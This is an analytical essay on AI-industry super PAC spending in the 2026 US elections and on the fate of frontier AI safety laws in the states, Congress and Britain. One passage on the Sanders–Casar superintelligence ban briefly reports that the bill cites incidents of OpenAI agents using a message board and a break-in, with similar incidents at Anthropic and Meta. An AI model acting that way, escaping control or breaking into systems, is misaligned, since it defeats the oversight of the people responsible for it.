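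AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Contributions from AI companies, executives and investors had passed $180 million by September, including gifts to groups that do not have to name their donors, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on election spending.

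### The two networks

Most of the money came through two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025, Mills reported. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it, according to CNN.

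The donor figures below come from Stan and from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings that Koltai (2026) examined in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders: $125 million between them | Anthropic: $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action |
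| Super PAC aimed at Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC aimed at Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

Public First Action does not have to disclose its donors, but its super PACs must report what it gives them, which came to about $24 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave on the condition that its gift not go towards elections. The condition may make little difference, because money that pays for a group's lobbying frees other donations for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

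Leading the Future paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke FEC rules. Paying through intermediaries makes it harder for the public to learn who produced an advertisement.

Both networks presented their spending as principled. When Anthropic made its first donation of $20 million in February 2026, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks this money, told WYSU (2026) that the fight mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Principle and commercial rivalry would produce the same advertisements, so the spending is not evidence of which mattered more.

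### Advertisements that left out AI

Leading the Future funded an online advertisement in Utah that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat running for Congress, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another in Texas that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Public First's super PACs also praised or attacked Trump depending on the audience. Advertisements from both networks often did not mention AI.

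Other reporters also found that the industry's advertisements tended to avoid AI. By April 2026, AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas, and Texas Tribune (2026) noted that advertisements like Gober's did not mention the technology. In Illinois, Political Bytes (2026) reports, the industry's advertisements brought up Democrats' votes for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. ArcaMax describes both networks as largely avoiding the subject of AI. Words like "often" and "largely" don't give the share of advertisements that left out AI, and even an exact count could mislead, since one expensive television campaign can reach more people than dozens of small online ones.

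Democratic candidates, meanwhile, often talked about technology companies. Tech Oversight cites estimates that campaigns in its 136 races spent a combined $60 million on advertisements about AI and the companies' accountability. Viewers were therefore more likely to hear about AI from a candidate attacking the industry than from groups the industry funded.

Leading the Future had an obvious reason to keep quiet about AI, because its position is unpopular. Large majorities tell pollsters they want AI companies to meet safety standards. Public First's silence is more revealing, because most voters in both parties share its position. Its consultants still chose to talk about Trump, presumably because they thought he would move more primary voters than AI safety would. This fits the polls, in which nearly everyone is concerned about AI but few people call it their top issue.

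The silence may have other causes. A super PAC that wants an ally in Congress can use any message that gets the ally elected, and it gains nothing from explaining its motives. Many of these advertisements also ran early in 2026, before data centres had become a common campaign theme. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said then that the debate over AI was in its infancy and would change over future elections. The network was willing to discuss AI policy when it wanted to influence legislation. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes an offshoot, Build American AI, which planned to spend millions on advertisements for national rather than state regulation.

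Tech Oversight argues that campaigns poll and test a message before paying to broadcast it, so 130 campaigns could hardly all be wrong about the appeal of attacking technology companies. The same reasoning would imply that Public First's tests showed AI safety had less appeal. Both inferences could be wrong, because consultants copy one another and sometimes misjudge voters. Still, both choices suggest that professionals believed anger at technology companies over bills and corruption could win votes, and doubted that a promise to test AI models would.

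Because the advertisements didn't discuss AI, winners also learn little from their victories about what voters think of it. A Republican who entered Congress after weeks of commercials calling him a MAGA warrior can't tell from his victory whether his voters want AI models tested, though he does know which network paid for the commercials and what it wants.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

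New York's 12th congressional district covers the middle of Manhattan. Registered Democrats outnumber Republicans there by seven to one, so the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 would in practice choose the successor to Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after serving in Congress since 1992. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI safety law, and made regulating AI a central part of his campaign.

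Leading the Future named Bores as its main target more than a year before the general election. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* says the group objected to his record on AI. But some of its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company whose software federal agents use in immigration enforcement. Bores has said he left Palantir over that work. The attack was odd coming from this group, because its backers include Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, according to the campaign site Bleeding the Future.

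The advertisements cost Leading the Future about $8 million. Estimates of the spending for Bores vary more widely:

| Reported by | Spending in support of Bores | Groups included |
|---|---|---|
| West Side Spirit | $11 million | Public First Action |
| NOTUS | $13 million | Public First's network |
| City & State | $18 million | Anthropic-linked super PACs and one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen |
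| AInauten | $19.3 million | Super PACs with ties to Anthropic |

Sledge found that Public First and Leading the Future together spent $21.3 million on the race. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $13 million, which is probably close to what Public First alone spent. With Larsen's money included, Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one.

Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, by 35.0% to 39.1% in the Associated Press count reported by AInauten. If about 2% of voters had switched from Lasher to Bores, the two would have tied, so the $8 million spent on attacks could have decided the race. But that would not explain why twice as much money on the other side failed to offset the attacks.

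Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. He had worked for Nadler, who endorsed him, and Michael Bloomberg's super PAC and much of the city's Democratic establishment also supported him. An endorsement from a popular incumbent can matter a lot in a primary, where every candidate has the same party label.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) says he became nationally prominent as Leading the Future's top target, and *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) describes a surge in his popularity. The attacks also brought Anthropic-linked groups into the race on his side. Without the attacks, he might have finished further behind. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...".

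The primary also didn't give voters much of a choice on AI. Lasher campaigned on AI safety too, as Stan notes, so a voter who cared only about that issue could reasonably have chosen either candidate.

Nadler's support and Lasher's local connections seem the most likely explanation for the result, though nobody can separate their effect from that of the advertising. The vote is poor evidence that New Yorkers rejected AI regulation. Leading the Future spent $8 million to keep one supporter of AI safety rules out of Congress, but another supporter won the nomination. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Lasher rebuffed both sides.

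### The retreat after Manhattan

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the Manhattan primary. They were much more cautious in the general election. Sledge calculates that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

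The network's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". A Democratic win in such a Republican state suggests a strong national swing, so the money may have made no difference or even narrowed Graham's defeat. But it did not stop Andrews from making data centres part of the race.

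The money itself became an issue in some campaigns. In North Carolina's 1st district, a Democratic advertisement attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout over support from an AI super PAC. More than 50 organisations, led by a group that also runs a boycott of ChatGPT, asked candidates to pledge to refuse Leading the Future's help. Voters who dislike wealthy donors influencing elections can dislike this spending without having an opinion about AI policy. The industry's money let its opponents connect AI with corruption in government, which ranked near the top in NBC's exit poll.

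Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) reported three days before the election that Leading the Future, a super PAC once promoted as a "death star" for candidates opposed to AI, was losing contributors. OpenAI's president was among its biggest donors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why win rates say so little

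Leading the Future still had a strong record after the Manhattan vote. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates the group had supported had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had lost. Jackson was a former congressman who had gone to prison for misusing campaign money, so his defeat is also weak evidence of voters' views on AI.

A group can easily achieve a high win rate by giving money to candidates who will win anyway. It has good reason to do so if it wants friends in Congress, since losing candidates can't help it there. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network and a model for Leading the Future, claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

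Suppose Fairshake's money had no effect whatever. It would still have won the 74 safe races, and by chance about half of the 18 competitive ones:

(74 + 9) / 92 = 90%

The actual figure was 84 out of 92, or 91%. A group that picked 74 favourites and tossed a coin for the other 18 would have done about as well.

Measuring success in dollars gives a different impression, because groups spend most where the result is in doubt:

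| Spending in 2026 | Success counted by race | Share of money that backed winners | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake, all races | 84 of 92 (91%) | About half | White |
| Crypto and AI super PACs, primaries | 80 of 88 (91%) | 72% | White, in *Election results* |
| All outside groups, general election | Side with more money won 230 of 332 (69%) | 44% | PaidForPolitics |

The share of money spent on winners is harder to inflate with safe seats, but it doesn't measure influence either. In the general election, 100% of the money from WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, backed winners, compared with 3% for SLF PAC, a Republican one. Strategists' skill probably doesn't explain a gap that large. Democrats had a good year, and any group that supported mostly Republicans in close races was going to do badly on this measure.

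In 1994, the economist Steven Levitt compared House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so that their personal qualities stayed roughly the same while their spending changed. He found that spending had very little effect on the result. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments, most of them on mail, phone calls and canvassing. Their best estimate was that such contact has no persuasive effect, on average, in general elections. It had more effect in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels.

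That may be one reason the AI networks spent most of their money on primaries. Even in primaries, heavy spending can fail. Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) describes New York City's 2025 Democratic mayoral primary, in which outside groups spent $26.6 million supporting Andrew Cuomo and opposing Zohran Mamdani, who won. Citizens Union favours public funding of campaigns and chose examples that support its position, but the mayoral race was the city's most expensive that year.

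An AI super PAC could measure the effect of its advertisements by randomly choosing which television markets receive them. But groups that rely on a reputation for deciding elections have little incentive to run that experiment and publish the result.

### Frightening the other candidates

Leading the Future could keep other politicians away from AI safety without beating Bores, or anyone else, if the prospect of its spending was enough to deter them. Spending as much against every member of the House as was spent against Bores would take about $3.5 billion, but threatening them costs much less. If 100 legislators are each thinking of sponsoring a bill to test AI models, and a super PAC can afford to attack three of them, each faces only a 3% chance of an attack. But a legislator who fears losing her seat, and expects few votes in return for the bill, may still decide not to sponsor it.

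Some evidence suggests that Leading the Future intended this. *The Influence Machine* cites an analysis on the web forum LessWrong, according to which the group wanted to "make an example" of Bores. Policy contacts in Washington told the analyst that members of Congress were being advised not to take positions in favour of AI safety. This claim is anonymous and third-hand, it comes from a forum where many people support regulation, and members may not have followed the advice.

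Deterrence is hard to detect because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. One test would compare state legislators who were planning to run for Congress with colleagues who were not, before and after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. If only those planning to run became less likely to sponsor AI safety bills, the campaign probably deterred them. The test would work best in states where federal pre-emption was not already discouraging all legislators from sponsoring such bills.

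Legislators' fear of AI super PACs, if they had any, may have faded by November. White argues that much of the crypto industry's leverage came from legislators' belief that its super PACs were unbeatable. One of them, Fairshake, took credit for defeating Sherrod Brown in Ohio in 2024. Two years later, the industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, and he won. Legislators who saw that race, or the Manhattan primary that made an unknown assembly member a national figure, have less reason to fear an AI super PAC. But Leading the Future still has $20 million, and its donors could replace what it spent at any time.

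### British spending limits

British law would have prevented a group like Leading the Future from running its campaign against Bores. In the year before the 2024 general election, a campaign group that was not a political party could spend roughly £760,000 across the United Kingdom, and no more than about £17,500 in any one constituency. The spending against Bores was more than 300 times the constituency limit. During the last weeks of a campaign, anyone promoting or attacking a particular candidate locally without a candidate's authorisation could spend only £700, and candidates themselves were limited to around £20,000 each. The law also bans political advertising on television and radio, apart from the free broadcasts that parties receive.

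These limits make it difficult for an AI company to frighten an individual MP with the prospect of a multimillion-pound attack campaign, but they do much less to limit its influence on a party. In 2024 a company registered and doing business in the UK could give a party as much as it liked, and a party contesting every seat in Great Britain could spend about £34 million. A company therefore had more reason to approach party leaders and ministers than to appeal to voters. The Electoral Commission's public register lists the larger donations, but not what donors hoped to get in return.

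## What legislators did, and what it meant for safety law

A member of the House has roughly 760,000 constituents and cannot poll them before every vote, so she relies on her staff to tell her what voters want. In April 2026, for *The Canvass Capitol Hill*, Punchbowl News and the public affairs firm LSG asked senior congressional staff to choose the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, 74% chose the economy, and only 6% chose AI and data centres.

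The figure was 7% among Democratic staff and 5% among Republicans. An earlier edition, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), covered 85 staffers. If the April survey was about as large, the 6% represents five people, and the difference between the parties is one person.

Staff were roughly right about voters' priorities at the time. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which issue Congress should put first, and 1% named AI. But PBS reported that opposition to data centres grew from 49% in a poll early in the year to 61% by the summer. In November, 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres crucial to their vote.

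### How staff misjudge opinion

A congressional staffer can be right that few constituents will base their vote on AI and still misjudge how many want companies to test their models. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, studied how accurately staffers judge public support for policies. In August 2016 they asked 101 chiefs of staff and legislative directors to estimate what percentage of people in their state or district supported each of five policies, then compared the answers with estimates of local opinion based on large national surveys.

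The staffers' guesses were poor. Support for background checks on gun sales ranged from 73% to 95% across the districts and states, and 91% of staffers underestimated it. Another question asked about limits on carbon dioxide emissions, and 78% underestimated support for those. Every Democratic staffer underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, while nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. Staffers whose bosses faced close races were generally no more accurate than the rest.

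Congressional staff told researchers that they log every call, letter and email in a database and review the totals when setting priorities. But the people who write in are not typical. Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for information also had less accurate views of their constituents. In an experiment, staff were more likely to treat a letter as representative of local opinion if it came from a business than if it came from ordinary constituents.

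Donations seem to matter too. The researchers gave half the staffers a list of statements and asked how many, but not which, applied to them. The other half got the same list plus a statement about changing their mind on a bill after a group donated to their boss. The difference between the two averages implied that about 45% had done so. That estimate is imprecise because each half had only about 50 people. Fewer than one in ten of the staffers invited took part in the survey.

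Nobody has repeated the study for AI. If legislative offices make the same errors on AI, one that hears from a technology company every week and from worried constituents twice a year may underestimate support for testing. Data centre opponents are harder to overlook because they phone, attend meetings and name the site they oppose.

### Two theories of salience and policy

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), the political scientists Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared public opinion with the law on 39 policies in all 50 US states. State policy matched majority opinion, which they called congruence, only about half the time. Congruence was more common on issues that received more news coverage, their measure of salience.

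Salience may not have caused all of that difference. Issues that get heavy newspaper coverage, such as abortion or the death penalty, also tend to be ones where voters can easily tell whether the law matches their view. They would find it harder to tell whether a state's rules on AI incident reports match what they want.

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains how managers benefit when voters aren't following an issue. Culpepper studied corporate takeover rules in several European countries and Japan, a subject that interested managers a great deal but voters very little. Managers usually got the rules they wanted because they knew more than the politicians did, sat on the informal committees that drafted the rules, and could influence how business journalists described the issue. These advantages counted for less on executive pay, which made voters angry.

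Most Americans want AI developers to meet safety standards, but few give the subject much weight when they vote. Both theories therefore predict that legislators will often ignore the majority on frontier safety laws and that the industry will usually win.

### California and New York

The industry won the first big contest in September 2024, when California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature had passed it. Democratic state senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down and to hire outside auditors. It would also have let the attorney general sue over serious harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Its supporters included safety groups, several prominent AI scientists, and more than 100 people from the film and television industry, some of whom had their own grievance over AI.

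Newsom then asked a group of academics to recommend something better, and Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, partly based on their report. Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

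The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. In arguing for it, they openly cited catastrophic risk and the public's right to know what companies had promised. The bill included plans for a public computing cluster, which gave researchers and small companies a reason to support it. Anthropic endorsed it, so the industry did not oppose it as a bloc.

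New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and its main sponsors, Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, spoke of AI-assisted weapons and of models acting outside human control. That December, The Verge reported that more than 150 parents had sent Governor Kathy Hochul a letter asking her to sign the bill without changes. ParentsTogether Action and Tech Oversight organised the letter, and some of the parents blamed technology products for their children's deaths. Hochul signed the bill, but only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. They dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

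The parents' letter shows that an organised group with a popular grievance will sometimes support a frontier safety law. The letter came six months after the legislature passed the bill, and it did not save the stronger version.

Culpepper's theory explains what these laws contain better than it explains why they passed. Companies blocked the toughest duties in both states, largely out of voters' sight. But small safety groups also had expertise and access, and few voters were watching them either. Quiet politics seems to favour organised, well-informed groups. These are usually businesses, but businesses disagreed with one another on AI.

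Lax and Phillips compare state policy with majority opinion. Two of the 50 states had a frontier safety law at the end of 2025, so if most people in every state wanted one, policy matched opinion in only 4% of states. This is a crude test, because legislators in a state like Nebraska may reasonably leave the job to Congress or to California, where most of the developers are based. Still, it gives no sign that broad support was enough to produce a law.

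### The fight over pre-emption

State laws matter more while Congress has none of its own, so companies that dislike them have asked the federal government to override them. There have been at least seven attempts since the spring of 2025:

| Date | Attempt | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Moratorium in Trump's budget bill | No enforcement of many AI laws for ten years, later cut to five | Senate removed it |
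| November–December 2025 | Addition to the annual defence bill | Similar | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits against states; loss of some broadband money | Signed; Justice Department sued over Colorado's law |
| March 2026 | White House framework | One "minimally burdensome" national standard | A recommendation to Congress |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Sponsors moved to a narrower bill |
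| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Laws like Colorado's give way where they conflict with federal rules | Proposed |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | No new state duties on developers in three areas | Not passed; under revision |

The first attempt failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium. Supporters of state laws talked about children's safety, musicians' voices, consumer fraud and deepfakes, and seldom had to mention catastrophe. Some of the most effective opponents held state office. Forty attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress against it, and the governors objected to Washington taking away their powers. Charities such as Common Sense Media and safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied alongside them.

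The margin overstates senators' opposition to pre-emption. Marsha Blackburn's withdrawal had already left the moratorium without enough votes, and senators were working through dozens of amendments in the middle of the night. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it. Republican leaders were trying again within five months, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

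After the defence bill plan failed, Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025 creating a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to cancel a state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more and more often six months after it.

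Colorado is the exception. Its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination by systems that make important decisions, such as whom to hire. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the Act with a law based on notifying people. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hurried legislators, but Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes to the Act since the day he signed it.

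In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development and, in exchange, required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. Trahan cited threats to national security and safety, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Unions, consumer groups and House Democrats quickly attacked the draft, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

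Seven weeks later, the sponsors took the frontier provisions out and introduced them as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It covers independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte argued for the bill by citing catastrophic risk and the need for clear rules for business, without relying on the concerns of parents or ratepayers.

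The FRONTIER Act also shows how a federal bill can separate frontier safety from the more popular causes allied with it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of a frontier safety law. It would leave alone state protections for minors, rules for companies that use AI and states' own purchasing of AI. Trump's executive order similarly told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety or most rules on data centre infrastructure. A senator who opposed the 2025 moratorium for the sake of children could vote for either plan, so Blackburn's objection would no longer protect California's frontier law.

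### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar proposed a far stricter bill in September 2026. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also pause development of the most advanced models until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing such a model. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

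The bill's sponsors relied heavily on loss of control to argue for it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites the OpenAI agents' message board and break-in, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and the danger of AI-designed bioweapons. It also blames "Big Tech oligarchs". It does not mention electricity bills or lost jobs.

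Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which gave the sponsors an existing network on the left. Common Dreams reports that he had led dozens of lawmakers in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Several people working at AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Support was weaker outside these groups. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

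Opponents of the ban also appealed to a popular grievance, the cost of living, which can evidently be used on either side of an argument about AI. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, said that more capable AI could lower costs for families, so a ban made no sense when policymakers were focused on affordability.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, also defines the systems it covers broadly. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Another provision covers models with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people or help design a biological weapon. Models already on sale may meet some of those tests. A broad ban is harder to evade, but it also gives many more companies and users a reason to fight it.

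Sanders had tried a different approach in March, when he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction. His office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* justifies the halt by "the safety of humanity". Under that bill, construction could resume only after Congress passed a law to stop AI companies releasing products that threatened workers, privacy, civil rights or humanity's future. The bill therefore bundled pressure for a safety law with the popular halt. Republican leaders controlled both chambers and let neither bill become law, so the two attempts don't show which argument legislators found more persuasive.

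### Labour's missing AI bill

The British government faced fewer obstacles than Sanders but has still not legislated. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. In that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for Parliament, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation but did not list a bill. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he expected to legislate within a year. He wanted to turn companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, independent of ministers.

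In January 2025 the government published a plan to speed up the use of AI. In February it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and joined the United States in refusing to sign an international declaration on AI at a summit in Paris. By June ministers had postponed the bill, partly because of the copyright dispute.

Ministers set the copyright dispute aside in March 2026 and still introduced no AI bill, so copyright now looks like a less important reason for the delay than staying in step with Trump and keeping AI companies in Britain. At the start of December 2026, the manifesto promise is more than two years old, and no British law requires developers to submit frontier models for testing. The closest substitute is the possible addition to the cyber security bill.

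The same sentence of the manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and Parliament made this an offence within a year of the election. The same party made both promises, with the same majority and deadline, which makes them unusually easy to compare. Ministers could define a sexual deepfake in a few clauses, hardly anyone would defend making one, and victims could describe the harm. A law on frontier AI needed technical thresholds, a regulator and companies' cooperation, and it risked a dispute with Washington.

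Voluntary testing also made delay easier. Leading developers already let the institute examine their models, so ministers could say that testing was happening and put off deciding whether to require it. Labour risked few votes by waiting, because although most Britons want AI companies closely regulated, no large opposition party has made the broken promise one of its main criticisms of the government.

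### Do popular grievances carry safety laws with them?

The six main grievances have had very different results. The shares in the concern column come from different questions, so they show roughly how widespread each worry is but can't be used to rank them.

| Grievance | Concern | Weight in the vote | Organised backing | Laws by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and bills | 76% of US midterm voters opposed one nearby | Top issue for 3%; with AI, crucial for 23% | Residents' groups, environmental groups, hundreds of candidates | Limits in dozens of towns; no national limit |
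| Job loss | 71% of Americans expect fewer jobs | No separate figure | Unions, without one agreed remedy | No major law in either country |
| Children and sexual deepfakes | British parents far more often worried than excited | No separate figure | Bereaved families, charities, attorneys general | Take It Down Act, state chatbot laws, British offences |
| Political deepfakes | 85% of Americans expected AI misinformation in the midterms | No separate figure | Mainly state legislators | Rules in 31 states, some of which courts have struck down |
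| Copyright | 10% of British interviewees raised creative work | No separate figure | Record companies, newspapers, unions | No new duty; British creators stopped an opt-out |
| Catastrophic risk | 73% of Americans concerned about human survival | About 2% both expect extinction and rank AI in their top two issues | Safety groups, researchers, Public First | Frontier laws, including California's and New York's |

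Public concern is a poor predictor of the legislation in the last column. A large majority worries about job loss, but that has led to almost no legislation, while two of the largest states have passed laws on catastrophic risk, which hardly anyone votes on. Organised advocacy is a better predictor, but it doesn't explain the lack of laws on job loss, since unions are organised too. The grievances that became law also came with a demand that legislators could write into a bill, such as removing an image within 48 hours or publishing a safety plan. Six cases are too few to separate these causes.

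Bundling a popular measure with a less popular one should work in theory, as long as the leaders who decide which bills reach a vote are willing to keep the popular one from passing separately. Suppose a legislator would gain a lot from voting to protect children from chatbots and lose a little from voting to make developers test their models. She would support a bill that did both. But if a colleague offers the children's provisions alone, she can get the credit for protecting children without voting for the testing requirement.

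Supporters of frontier safety have not had such leaders. California and New York passed their chatbot and frontier rules as separate laws. In Britain, ministers planned to combine safety with copyright and ended up with neither. In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan had to remove the frontier provisions from their large package. The best example of popular complaints helping safety is the 2025 moratorium, when the grievances of parents and musicians protected state frontier laws. This worked because the moratorium threatened popular laws and frontier laws together. Later proposals have exempted the popular ones.

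Some evidence also suggests that voters' other grievances about AI crowded out safety law. By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one that would have required audits and incident reports from advanced developers. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none had reached the House floor. The same week, the House passed a bill about data centres' effect on energy costs. It would only require state regulators to consider a standard for charging data centres the full cost of new power, so members could vote to oppose high energy costs seven weeks before an election without forcing anyone to lower them.

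The audit bill might have been delayed anyway, because it also raised the argument over pre-emption. Chatbot laws did not crowd out frontier laws in California or New York, and British ministers had time for an AI bill but chose not to introduce one. Crowding out seems to be a risk in Congress, where floor time is short, but it does not explain most of the delay so far.

Some campaigners would rather not rely on passing laws in stages. Mills reports that Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, understood the case for starting with protections for children but thought AI was moving too fast for that. He wanted one comprehensive law with product liability and an agency able to evaluate models before release. A larger bill would attract more supporters but also more opponents, and the Great American AI Act drew many opponents within hours.

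### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration. Voters have given Democrats some encouragement. Mills reports that when Cygnal asked which industries the party should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. However, only 1% in Cygnal's polling said AI had driven their vote.

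Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) lists three main subjects for new bills: electricity costs from data centres, independent testing of advanced models, and companies' liability for harm. Two days after the election, Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, named energy costs as a priority. Trahan plans to pursue testing and liability. If energy costs get floor time while testing and liability get hearings, Congress's order of priorities will follow voters' complaints.

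Any of these bills will need Republican votes. With 259 House seats and 54 Senate seats, Democrats would need six Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 31 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate. Nearly all of those Republicans would be defying a president of their own party, and most would have heard little about model testing from their voters.

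That makes must-pass bills attractive. A president cannot veto one clause of a bill, so Trump could block a testing requirement in the defence bill only by vetoing the whole bill. Republican leaders tried to pass pre-emption the same way in 2025 and failed, because opponents could also threaten to hold up the defence bill. A provision that survives will probably be modest. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes that prospect and argues that the veto should push Congress towards light regulation.

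Legislators could also bargain over state laws. On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place, Broadband Breakfast reported. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York allows 72 hours, so a federal limit of seven days would override California's rule but not New York's. It would be harder to decide which law was more protective if one state demanded faster reports and another demanded better audits. Companies that want one national rule would also gain much less from a floor than from the original bill's ban on new state duties.

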